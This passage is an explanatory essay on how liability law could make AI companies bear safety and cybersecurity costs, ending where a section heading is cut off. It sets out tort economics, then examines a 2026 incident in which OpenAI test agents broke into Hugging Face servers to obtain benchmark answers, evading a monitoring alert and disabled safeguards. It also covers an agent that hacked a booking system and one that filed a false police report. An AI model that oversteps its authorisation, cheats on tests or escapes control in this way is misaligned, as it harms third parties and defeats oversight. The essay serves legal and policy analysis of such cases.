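# Changing Liability Law So That Companies Bear the Cost of AI Safety and Cybersecurity Risks

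## How liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm

Liability law settles who pays when one person or company harms another. A company that a court finds liable must pay the victim damages, money to make up for the loss. The law already covers companies that build and use AI systems. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, OpenAI alone faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance.

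Many such claims belong to tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The United States has little regulation of what a developer (the company that trains an AI model and controls its design) must do before release. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan expects tort law to be the main way of governing AI until that changes, which is why there is interest in improving it. The proposals rely on an economic account of accidents that is much older than modern AI and fairly simple, at least until the harm gets very large.

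### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than the person whose activity causes it. Harvard's *Legal Theory* gives the example of a person who could install a device that would prevent an injury to a neighbour. If the device costs less than the injury, installing it makes the two better off overall, but a person who will never have to pay for the injury saves money by doing nothing. If the law makes that person pay, they bear (or "internalise") the cost and so have a reason to prevent the harm.

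A developer is in much the same position when deciding how thoroughly to test whether a new model can break into computers. Testing costs money and delays the release, but much of the benefit goes to strangers whose computers the model would otherwise have damaged.

Customers give companies some reason to prevent harm even without liability. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains when they do. If diners knew how clean each restaurant's kitchen was, a dirty restaurant would lose business, and liability would add nothing. But if diners know only how clean restaurants are on average, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for it, and standards stay low. Strangers to the business, such as a pedestrian hit by a taxi, cannot take their business elsewhere. Buyers of AI services are probably closer to the diners who know only the average, and most victims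 of a hacking incident are strangers.

Tort law also compensates victims and punishes wrongdoers (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). But it compensates victims at far greater expense than ordinary insurance does. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The economic case for liability therefore has to rest largely on prevention, and we need evidence, rather than theory alone, to establish how much harm it prevents.

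### What a victim has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of such a claim. Researchers at an AI company, testing what a powerful model can do, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a gap in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes a lot of property damage.

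A victim who sues has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is the easy part here, because a company must take reasonable care not to harm the body or property of anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Breach means the company failed to take that care. Courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice, so a company that skipped a safeguard its competitors use starts at a disadvantage.

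To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the breach was a proximate cause of it, meaning that the connection was close enough for the law to impose liability. In practice, proximate cause mostly depends on whether the company could reasonably have anticipated the injury.

Damage normally means bodily injury or harm to property. The economic loss rule bars most tort claims for purely financial loss. If the worm wrecks a factory's equipment, the factory can sue, but a shop that loses a week's sales because its payment provider went down may well have no claim. This is a problem for cybersecurity, where lost business can be much of the harm an attack causes.

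Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove breach, and the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as storing explosives and keeping wild animals. Product liability, which covers harm caused by defective products and applies to their makers and sellers, is often called strict liability too, but van der Merwe and colleagues more accurately describe it as strict in some respects and close to negligence in others. Under all of these rules, the victim must still prove causation and damage.

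### How much care is reasonable

The best-known explanation of how liability encourages companies to prevent harm comes from a lawsuit over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. The owner sought damages from the companies whose workers had mishandled the mooring lines. The companies argued that the owner had been careless too.

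In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge on the Second Circuit, expressed the test for negligence as a formula. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Hand accepted that a bargee could not be expected to stay aboard all the time, but he found that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

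Suppose a company applying the test has a 5% chance each year of a security breach that would cost other people $100 million. Spending $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1%, lowering the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) from $5 million to $1 million. The precaution reduces expected harm by $4 million and costs $2 million, so omitting it is negligent. A second safeguard, also costing $2 million a year, would lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by only $500,000, so a court applying the test would not require it.

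The value of a precaution depends on how much harm it prevents. Hand's formula counts all of the expected harm, P times L, which fits a precaution that removes the risk entirely. Shavell's version is more exact because it accounts for how the risk changes with spending on care. If x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm, the right amount of care minimizes x + p(x)h.

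Both liability rules push a company towards that amount. In the example, the company's expected yearly costs are as follows.

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million in damages | $2 million for the precaution |
| Strict liability | $5 million in damages | $2 million for the precaution and $1 million in damages |

Under either rule the company takes the precaution, but courts have to decide different things. Under strict liability, a judge needs to establish only that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, the court has to work out how much care was right and whether the company took it. Hand put no figures into his formula, and for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), estimates of P, the probability of harm, are often close to guesses. If courts set the standard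 wrongly or misjudge what a company did, companies can end up spending too much or too little on care.

### Care and activity

The rules also differ over the last $1 million. Under negligence the careful company owes nothing, so its victims bear that remaining harm.

A company chooses its level of activity as well as its level of care. For drivers, care is how safely they drive, and activity is how many miles they drive. Shavell observed in 1980 that under negligence, a driver who always drives carefully will never have to pay for an accident, and so has no reason to consider the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Careful taxi firms likewise don't pay for the injuries their taxis still cause, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, firms must pay for those injuries, so fares rise to include the expected cost and people take fewer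 rides.

Suppose the product in the earlier example earns $2.5 million a year before the cost of the precaution and $500,000 after it. The product still imposes $1 million of expected harm on other people, so society would be better off without it. The company would still sell it under negligence. Under strict liability, it would face $3 million in costs against $2.5 million in earnings, so it would drop, shrink or change the product.

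Courts could in principle consider how much someone engages in an activity when judging reasonable care. Shavell says they mostly don't because they lack the knowledge. A judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. With AI, a court can probably judge whether a developer tested a model properly, but it would be much harder to decide in a lawsuit whether the developer should have trained that model at all.

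The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care. Shavell gives the example of research into safety technology, which a firm will do too little of under negligence. This may be the most important application to AI, because some of the precautions one would want a developer to take do not exist yet.

Strict liability is not always the better rule, because victims also choose how often to do things that expose them to harm. A pedestrian sure of full compensation has less reason to stay off a dangerous road. Shavell proved that no rule based on the care taken and the harm done leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. Strict liability is better where controlling the injurer's activity matters more, typically because the victims are only going about their ordinary lives, as with explosives and wild animals. Courts, however,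 generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous before they impose strict liability. Shavell (2018) rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

Strict liability can also discourage products that benefit society overall. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for frontier models partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to people who don't pay for it. If the unprofitable product above also gave outsiders $800,000 a year in free benefits, society would gain $300,000 a year from it, but strict liability would still make it unprofitable to sell. The strength of this objection depends on how large AI's uncaptured benefits are compared with its uncompensated harms, and nobody has measured either very well.

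### Harm larger than the company

The argument so far assumes that the company can pay the damages it owes. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. The part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the basic case of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

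A firm worth $10 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and a $100 million precaution might halve that chance. The precaution would reduce society's expected harm by 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, which is well above its cost. But the firm can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only 0.5% of that, or $50 million, and it would not buy the precaution.

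That calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the precaution saves the firm more, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. It avoids its whole expected payment of $100 million (1% of $10 billion), so it would break even on a precaution priced at $100 million. At $90 million, it would buy the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell concluded that the problem is milder under negligence for this reason, although the result depends on courts being able to recognise due care.

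A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses Shavell's ranking when care costs money rather than effort, as he had assumed. A firm can't lose money in court that it has already spent on safety, so care is slightly cheaper under strict liability than it looks. The reversal does not appear with the numbers above, because this adjustment raises the firm's saving under strict liability only from $50 million to $50.5 million, still far less than the care costs.

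Insolvency also distorts firms' decisions about which activities to take on. Without the precaution, the firm's activity carries $500 million of expected harm, but the firm counts only $100 million of it, so it will go ahead with a project that earns $200 million even if the project costs everyone else far more. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

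Liability also gives companies less reason to prevent harm when victims don't sue. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. If only one victim in four can trace the harm to the company, the company expects to pay for only a quarter of it. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by four in the cases that succeed, and economists defend punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation, to punish or deter) partly on that ground. The correction works worst for the largest harms, because a fourfold award is even more likely to exceed what the company owns.

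Shavell considered several remedies for insolvency, including compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, criminal penalties, direct regulation of safety, and extending liability to a solvent party with some control over the injurer. He found drawbacks in all of them. A minimum-asset rule, for instance, shuts out small firms that could easily cover the harm they are expected to cause on average, even if they could not cover the worst harm they might cause.

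### Liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on who knows more about the risks, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and administrative cost. Liability works well where companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their precautions. It also costs little to administer when no harm occurs. Regulation works well where companies could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued, because it can require precautions in advance.

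Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But the worst harms could exceed a developer's assets, and victims may struggle to trace the source of lesser harms, which favours regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes from a formal model that using both is generally better than using either alone in such mixed cases. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), he would use liability in full and add a tax on expected harm only to make up for the suits that victims never bring.

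Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to back it up afterwards. Regulation alone leaves the activity problem unsolved, because a company that follows every rule pays nothing for any harm it still causes.

### Who makes the rules, and who might pay

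Judges made most American tort law, one case at a time, and each of the fifty states has its own version. This method adapts well to new technology, but slowly. A suit can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before a court clarifies the law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, is trying to speed up the process with *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to give courts and legislatures principles on liability for bodily injury and property damage. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two professors leading the project, said when it began in 2024 that there were too few decided cases to summarise.

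State legislatures can change judge-made liability law, either for AI in particular or for everyone. Congress can also change it and can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but it must act under a constitutional power, such as its power over interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federal statute may displace all state law on a subject or only part of it, depending on how Congress drafts the statute.

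A liability rule has to specify which company it applies to. The chain from a model to the person it harms usually includes a developer, a deployer (a company that uses an AI system or offers it to others) and a user, and often a cloud provider that hosts the model or a firm that has customised it. Axios reports an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as using websites) to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user could have watched the agent more closely, and the deployer could have restricted what it could do on other people's websites. Only the developer could have trained the model differently, and it has little financial reason to do so if the user has to pay for all the harm.

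## Hold companies responsible for what their AI agents do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to. They were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym and, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), they broke in to get the answers. Because OpenAI had both built the agents and set them running, there was no customer or user to share the blame, which makes the breach an unusually clear test case for who pays when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

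The known harm is modest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service. The victims seem to have lost mostly staff time and the secrecy of their data, and the economic loss rule tends to bar negligence claims for such losses. Computer-crime statutes matter here partly because they let victims sue for the cost of cleaning up.

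OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers (programs that detect and block high-risk hacking) that protect its commercial products. The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the finding that the safeguards in those products would have detected the incident as unsafe. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the agents, but the people on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

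Those facts would support a claim of negligent containment, but they would help much less in proving that OpenAI meant to break in.

### Intent in computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, is a criminal statute, but it also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation. Victims can usually sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. They have two years to sue, so Hugging Face could bring a claim until July 2028.

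The difficulty is that the Act's basic offence requires intent. It consists of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A company can hardly intend an intrusion it does not know about. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish note in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, see a way around this in a provision on recklessness. A prosecutor or a victim could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software flaws, disabled the safeguards and left it a restricted link to the internet. But the provision covers only someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Disabling the safeguards may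 well have been reckless, but the provision would not apply unless OpenAI intended the access.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because both defendants intended the access and misjudged its effects. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and crashed many of them. Morris had not meant to crash anything, but he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had sent on purpose and that had damaged a car's systems. OpenAI, by contrast, intended to run a test and did not expect the access.

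The Act also helps developers by ruling out civil suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim who argues that OpenAI built its agents badly would probably have to sue under another law.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Such an order can change prosecutors' priorities, but it cannot remove the intent requirement.

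British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone had that intent in the Hugging Face case. Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised. The firm raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm to computers.

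California's computer-access statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, is more promising for victims. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer system. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent, and "causes to be accessed" fits a company that acts through software.

A plaintiff still has to show that somebody knew. One way would be to prove wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court said recklessness and negligence are not enough. According to what OpenAI has disclosed, the June alert concerned agents moving around inside its own network. Staff who knew of that had good reason to worry, but having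 reason to worry falls short of believing that the agents were probably inside another company's servers.

The other way is to rely on what the agents "knew". The research nonprofit METR studied the agents' written reasoning and found that some of it described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a human contractor had written that before breaking into a server, a court could easily find knowledge. It is an open question whether a court can find knowledge in a model's written reasoning and then attribute it to the company, and much of this area of law depends on the answer.

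### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system it developed, modified or used may not defend itself by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

Air Canada tried this argument in 2024, when it told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay him. Courts would probably have rejected most versions of this defence without AB 316, so the statute may change less than its wording suggests, but it saves plaintiffs from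 arguing the point in every case.

Even if a company cannot defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted on its own, the plaintiff still has to prove the claim. Suppose a delivery firm's AI agent deletes a supplier's database while trying to fix a late order, and the supplier sues for negligence. The supplier must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the firm can still argue that it took every reasonable precaution.

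The firm may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, because section 1714.46 lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. This is the section's weakest point. "The agent did it by itself" and "we could not have predicted that the agent would do it" are different arguments in law, but the same evidence supports both, so a developer's lawyer can drop the first and make the second. How much AB 316 achieves will depend on how strictly judges distinguish the two arguments and on how often agents misbehave, because after enough incidents it becomes hard to call the next one unforeseeable.

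The section also does little to change intent requirements. When the law requires that a defendant acted "knowingly", a company can still argue that it did not know, because this denies part of the plaintiff's case and is not the defence that AB 316 forbids.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small nonprofit, filed the first suit over the breach on September 29, 2026, against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that CNBC called it apparently the first public case to seek to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

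LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing others to access them, by taking data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST says about 700 agents took part in the attack. It cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

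LASST argues knowledge by both of the routes described above. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it alleges that the agents accessed Hugging Face "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Its best evidence for wilful blindness may be the timeline. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, and that the agents were using leaked Hugging Face credentials by July 10. A court could infer from this that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and carried on anyway, but it would need more evidence to infer that OpenAI expected them to attack someone else.

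LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. Only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue directly under Section 502, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach.

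That argument has support in California case law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could sue an insurer because the association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The court required the work to serve the organisation's existing mission and to be separate from preparing the lawsuit. LASST mainly brings legal cases about the safety of science and technology, so OpenAI will presumably argue that the briefings were part of the same project as the lawsuit.

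Liability can fail as a deterrent even when a victim knows exactly who harmed it, because the victim may not sue. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were "structural reasons" why it was doing nothing. Whatever those reasons are, a business that works with the large developers may not want to sue one of them.

LASST is asking for two injunctions rather than damages, so neither would make OpenAI pay for the harm it has already caused. The first would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. Because it covers only knowing access, it would mostly repeat what section 502 already prohibits, although a company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt. The second would forbid unfair business practices that threaten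 serious harm to the public. This broader injunction could affect how OpenAI tests its models, which is what Whitmer says he wants. LASST borrows the economists' language, calling OpenAI's habit of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair practice. OpenAI says it has taken a series of actions since the breach and that the suit is "completely without merit".

In August a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the breach, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). On September 28 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

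California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, also in San Francisco. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta claims that the company's weak safeguards violated consumer protection law, that its promises about safety were deceptive, and that it has created a public nuisance. He argues that science-fiction talk of rogue AI obscures a simpler story, in which the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This argument would counter a defence that AB 316 still allows, that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do.

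Bonta's suit avoids several of LASST's problems. The attorney general sues for the public and does not have to show an injury of his own. His deception and nuisance claims also do not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face. To decide the deception claim, the court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. California courts have been fairly generous with such claims. In 2017 an appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Other states' courts have been stricter. In 2021 Oklahoma's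 highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law should cover the marketing of a lawful product. Bonta's claim also differs from the lead paint case because most of the danger he describes lies in the future, while the paint was already in homes.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He is also seeking financial penalties, according to Katz, but these might be small. The Unfair Competition Law caps them at $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.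 The order to give up profits could matter more, but it would require working out how much OpenAI earned by testing models unsafely, and at least one of the models was not yet on sale.

The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which objects to the public having to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. Much of that cost falls on companies and agencies that have never dealt with OpenAI but now have to pay for better defences. An ordinary tort suit would not recover this spending, because organisations that have not been attacked have nothing to sue over. Penalties and lost profits could make OpenAI bear some of the cost, but the amounts would not be based on what these organisations spend.

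OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened since the breach. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted emails.

Four nonprofits had already taken up the point about the rest of the industry in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and LASST is among their lawyers. They list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. They argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems but keep building more capable ones. If they are right, the relevant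 act is the decision to develop and run such agents at all, which negligence law handles worst.

None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on liability yet.

### Changing the rule by statute

Congress could close the intent gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents, and Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act. Any such law has to specify whose state of mind matters. Congress could keep the requirement of intentional access and treat an agent's access as the company's own. Or it could make it unlawful to run an agent recklessly or negligently if the agent then breaks into a computer. Mishcon de Reya raises the possibility of a similar offence in Britain.

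These approaches would treat a careful company differently. Suppose a developer contains its agents as well as anyone knows how, and one still gets out and attacks a hospital. The developer owes the hospital nothing under a recklessness or negligence rule, but has to pay for the harm if the law treats the agent's access as the developer's own.

There is good reason to limit the second approach to civil claims, because tort law commonly makes companies pay for damage they did not intend, but convicting a company of a crime on that basis is much harder to justify. A federal law would also have to either allow private suits or fund a public body to bring them. If it displaced state law, it could remove the California claims described above, so a weak federal law might leave victims worse off than no federal law at all.

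### Treating an agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, courts already make employers pay for the torts that employees commit in the course of their work, regardless of what the employer knew or how carefully it chose, trained and supervised them. If a supermarket's driver runs a red light on a delivery and injures a pedestrian, the supermarket must pay the pedestrian even if the driver had a clean record.

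The economic case for this rule is that employees usually cannot pay for serious harm. If only the driver were liable, the pedestrian would bear most of the loss, and the supermarket would have little reason to fit speed limiters or allow more time for deliveries. The case is even stronger for AI agents, which own nothing and cannot pay damages, so liability can deter harm only if a company is liable.

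Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and one in every 100,000 ends with an agent breaking into someone's computer, at an average cost to the victim of $200,000. That is ten break-ins and $2 million in harm a year. A $500,000 monitoring system would stop half of the break-ins. Because it would prevent $1 million in harm, a court would find the company negligent for not installing it. Once the company installs the system, it owes nothing for the other five break-ins under a negligence rule, but it still owes $1 million a year for them under vicarious liability. Vicarious liability therefore gives the company a reason to look for a better way of training its agents, even one that no court has heard of and no competitor uses.

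Vicarious liability is still narrower than strict liability. If the same agents sometimes crashed a badly built website by sending it a few ordinary requests, the company would have to pay under strict liability for all harm its agents cause. It would not have to pay under vicarious liability, because a person who sent those requests would have done nothing wrong.

The Hugging Face breach shows how far apart the rules are in practice.

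| Rule | What Hugging Face would have to prove about OpenAI | What it would have to prove about the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | It intended the access | They got in without authorisation |
| California's section 502 | It knowingly caused the access | They got in without permission |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Their conduct was foreseeable |
| Vicarious liability | It was running the agents | They did what would be a tort if a person did it, in the course of their assigned work |

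Vicarious liability has its own limit, because it covers only what employees do within the scope of their job. A supermarket driver who abandons the delivery route to rob a bank is no longer doing the supermarket's work. OpenAI's agents seem to have stayed within that scope, since they took the data to score better on the test OpenAI had given them, and employees who cheat to meet a target are generally still trying to do their job. OpenAI could respond that it wanted to measure the agents' abilities and that stealing the answers defeated the purpose, but that seems a weak argument.

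*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) weakens it further. A drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship in dry dock turned some wheels on the dock wall and flooded the dock, for no known reason. The Second Circuit held the government liable. It reasoned that sailors on shore leave do get drunk, and that an enterprise should not escape responsibility for accidents characteristic of what it does. Escaping test environments and taking shortcuts to a high score look like characteristic risks of running capable agents without safeguards.

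A deployer can fairly object that employers can interview people, learn their habits and dismiss them, while a small firm that rents an agent from a developer may have no idea how it was trained. Vicarious liability normally depends on the right to control how the work is done, and control of a rented agent is divided between the developer and the deployer. The developer can object that it supplied a tool and employed nobody. Neither objection weakens the claim against OpenAI, which controlled everything, but both will make ordinary commercial cases harder for courts to decide. A statute would do better to name the responsible company than to leave judges to decide which one counts as the employer.

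Users can also steer an agent into wrongdoing. If a criminal tricks a company's agent into attacking a bank, the closest human case is an employee deceived by a fraudster. The employer would pay only if the employee had been careless. The same test is workable for agents, because a court can ask whether a reasonably careful person in the agent's position would have refused.

### Whether an AI can commit a tort

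The most serious legal objection is that vicarious liability is secondary, meaning that an employer is liable for a tort that the employee has committed. Committing a tort means breaching a legal duty, and only legal persons (human beings and bodies such as companies) have legal duties. An AI agent therefore cannot commit a tort, so there is no tort for which the company could be vicariously liable.

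American agency law supports the premise. In its 2006 restatement of that law, the American Law Institute wrote that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is merely an instrument of the person who uses it. A court that follows this view would treat an AI agent like a faulty crane, so the plaintiff would again have to prove that the company was negligent.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors at Yale, answer the objection in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, but worry that any rule requiring intention would then give companies immunity whenever they used a program in place of a person. They propose judging AI agents by objective standards, which the law already uses for people in many settings. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results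 of their actions, or it can disregard intention and compare the conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin treat the program as acting for the people who design, deploy and use it, so holding the program to a standard means holding those people to it. They insist that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

A court could assess the Hugging Face breach without deciding whether the agents understood anything. It could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that using leaked credentials to enter another company's servers was unauthorised, and such a person obviously would have. Cases are harder when an agent's conduct has no close human equivalent. The agents took about 17,000 actions in under two days, and no person can work at that speed or keep track of that much at once. Courts would have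 to decide case by case whether an agent should have noticed a risk that no human would have noticed, or may be excused for an error that no human would make.

Ayres and Balkin's approach is also limited, because they mostly want courts to require reasonable steps to reduce risk. If "objective standards" means only that the company must act reasonably, the result is ordinary negligence, and the careful developer whose agent attacks a hospital still pays nothing. Their argument supports full vicarious liability only if the court applies the standard to the agent's conduct and makes the company pay whenever the agent fails to meet it.

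*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) answers this objection by proposing that the law place duties on AI agents themselves. Today's models can read statutes and reason about them, so they could be designed to refuse illegal orders. An agent could have duties without rights, so it would not need the full legal status of a person. The law made a similar change when it began to treat corporations as capable of wrongdoing. If an agent has a duty not to enter computers without permission, then it breached that duty at Hugging Face, and the employer analogy applies without any need to pretend that the agent did wrong.

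The usual worry about this proposal is that companies could escape liability by blaming the agent, much as Air Canada tried to. That would be a real danger if the agent's duty replaced the company's liability, but much less of one if the duty only supplies the missing first step and the law makes the company pay. The duty gives developers a clear target for training, but the proposal still depends heavily on company liability because an agent with no assets cannot pay for breaching its duty.

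A legislature could also make companies liable without treating AI agents like employees. Dogs have no legal duties and cannot commit torts, but California makes an owner pay when their dog bites someone in a public place, even if the owner had no reason to think the dog was dangerous. A statute on AI agents could be nearly as short as the dog-bite law, naming the company that has to pay and listing the conduct it pays for, starting with entering computers without permission. The objection that an AI cannot commit a tort is a good reason for a judge to hesitate before extending the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts, but it does not prevent a legislature from passing such a statute.

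## Let courts develop the law of negligence

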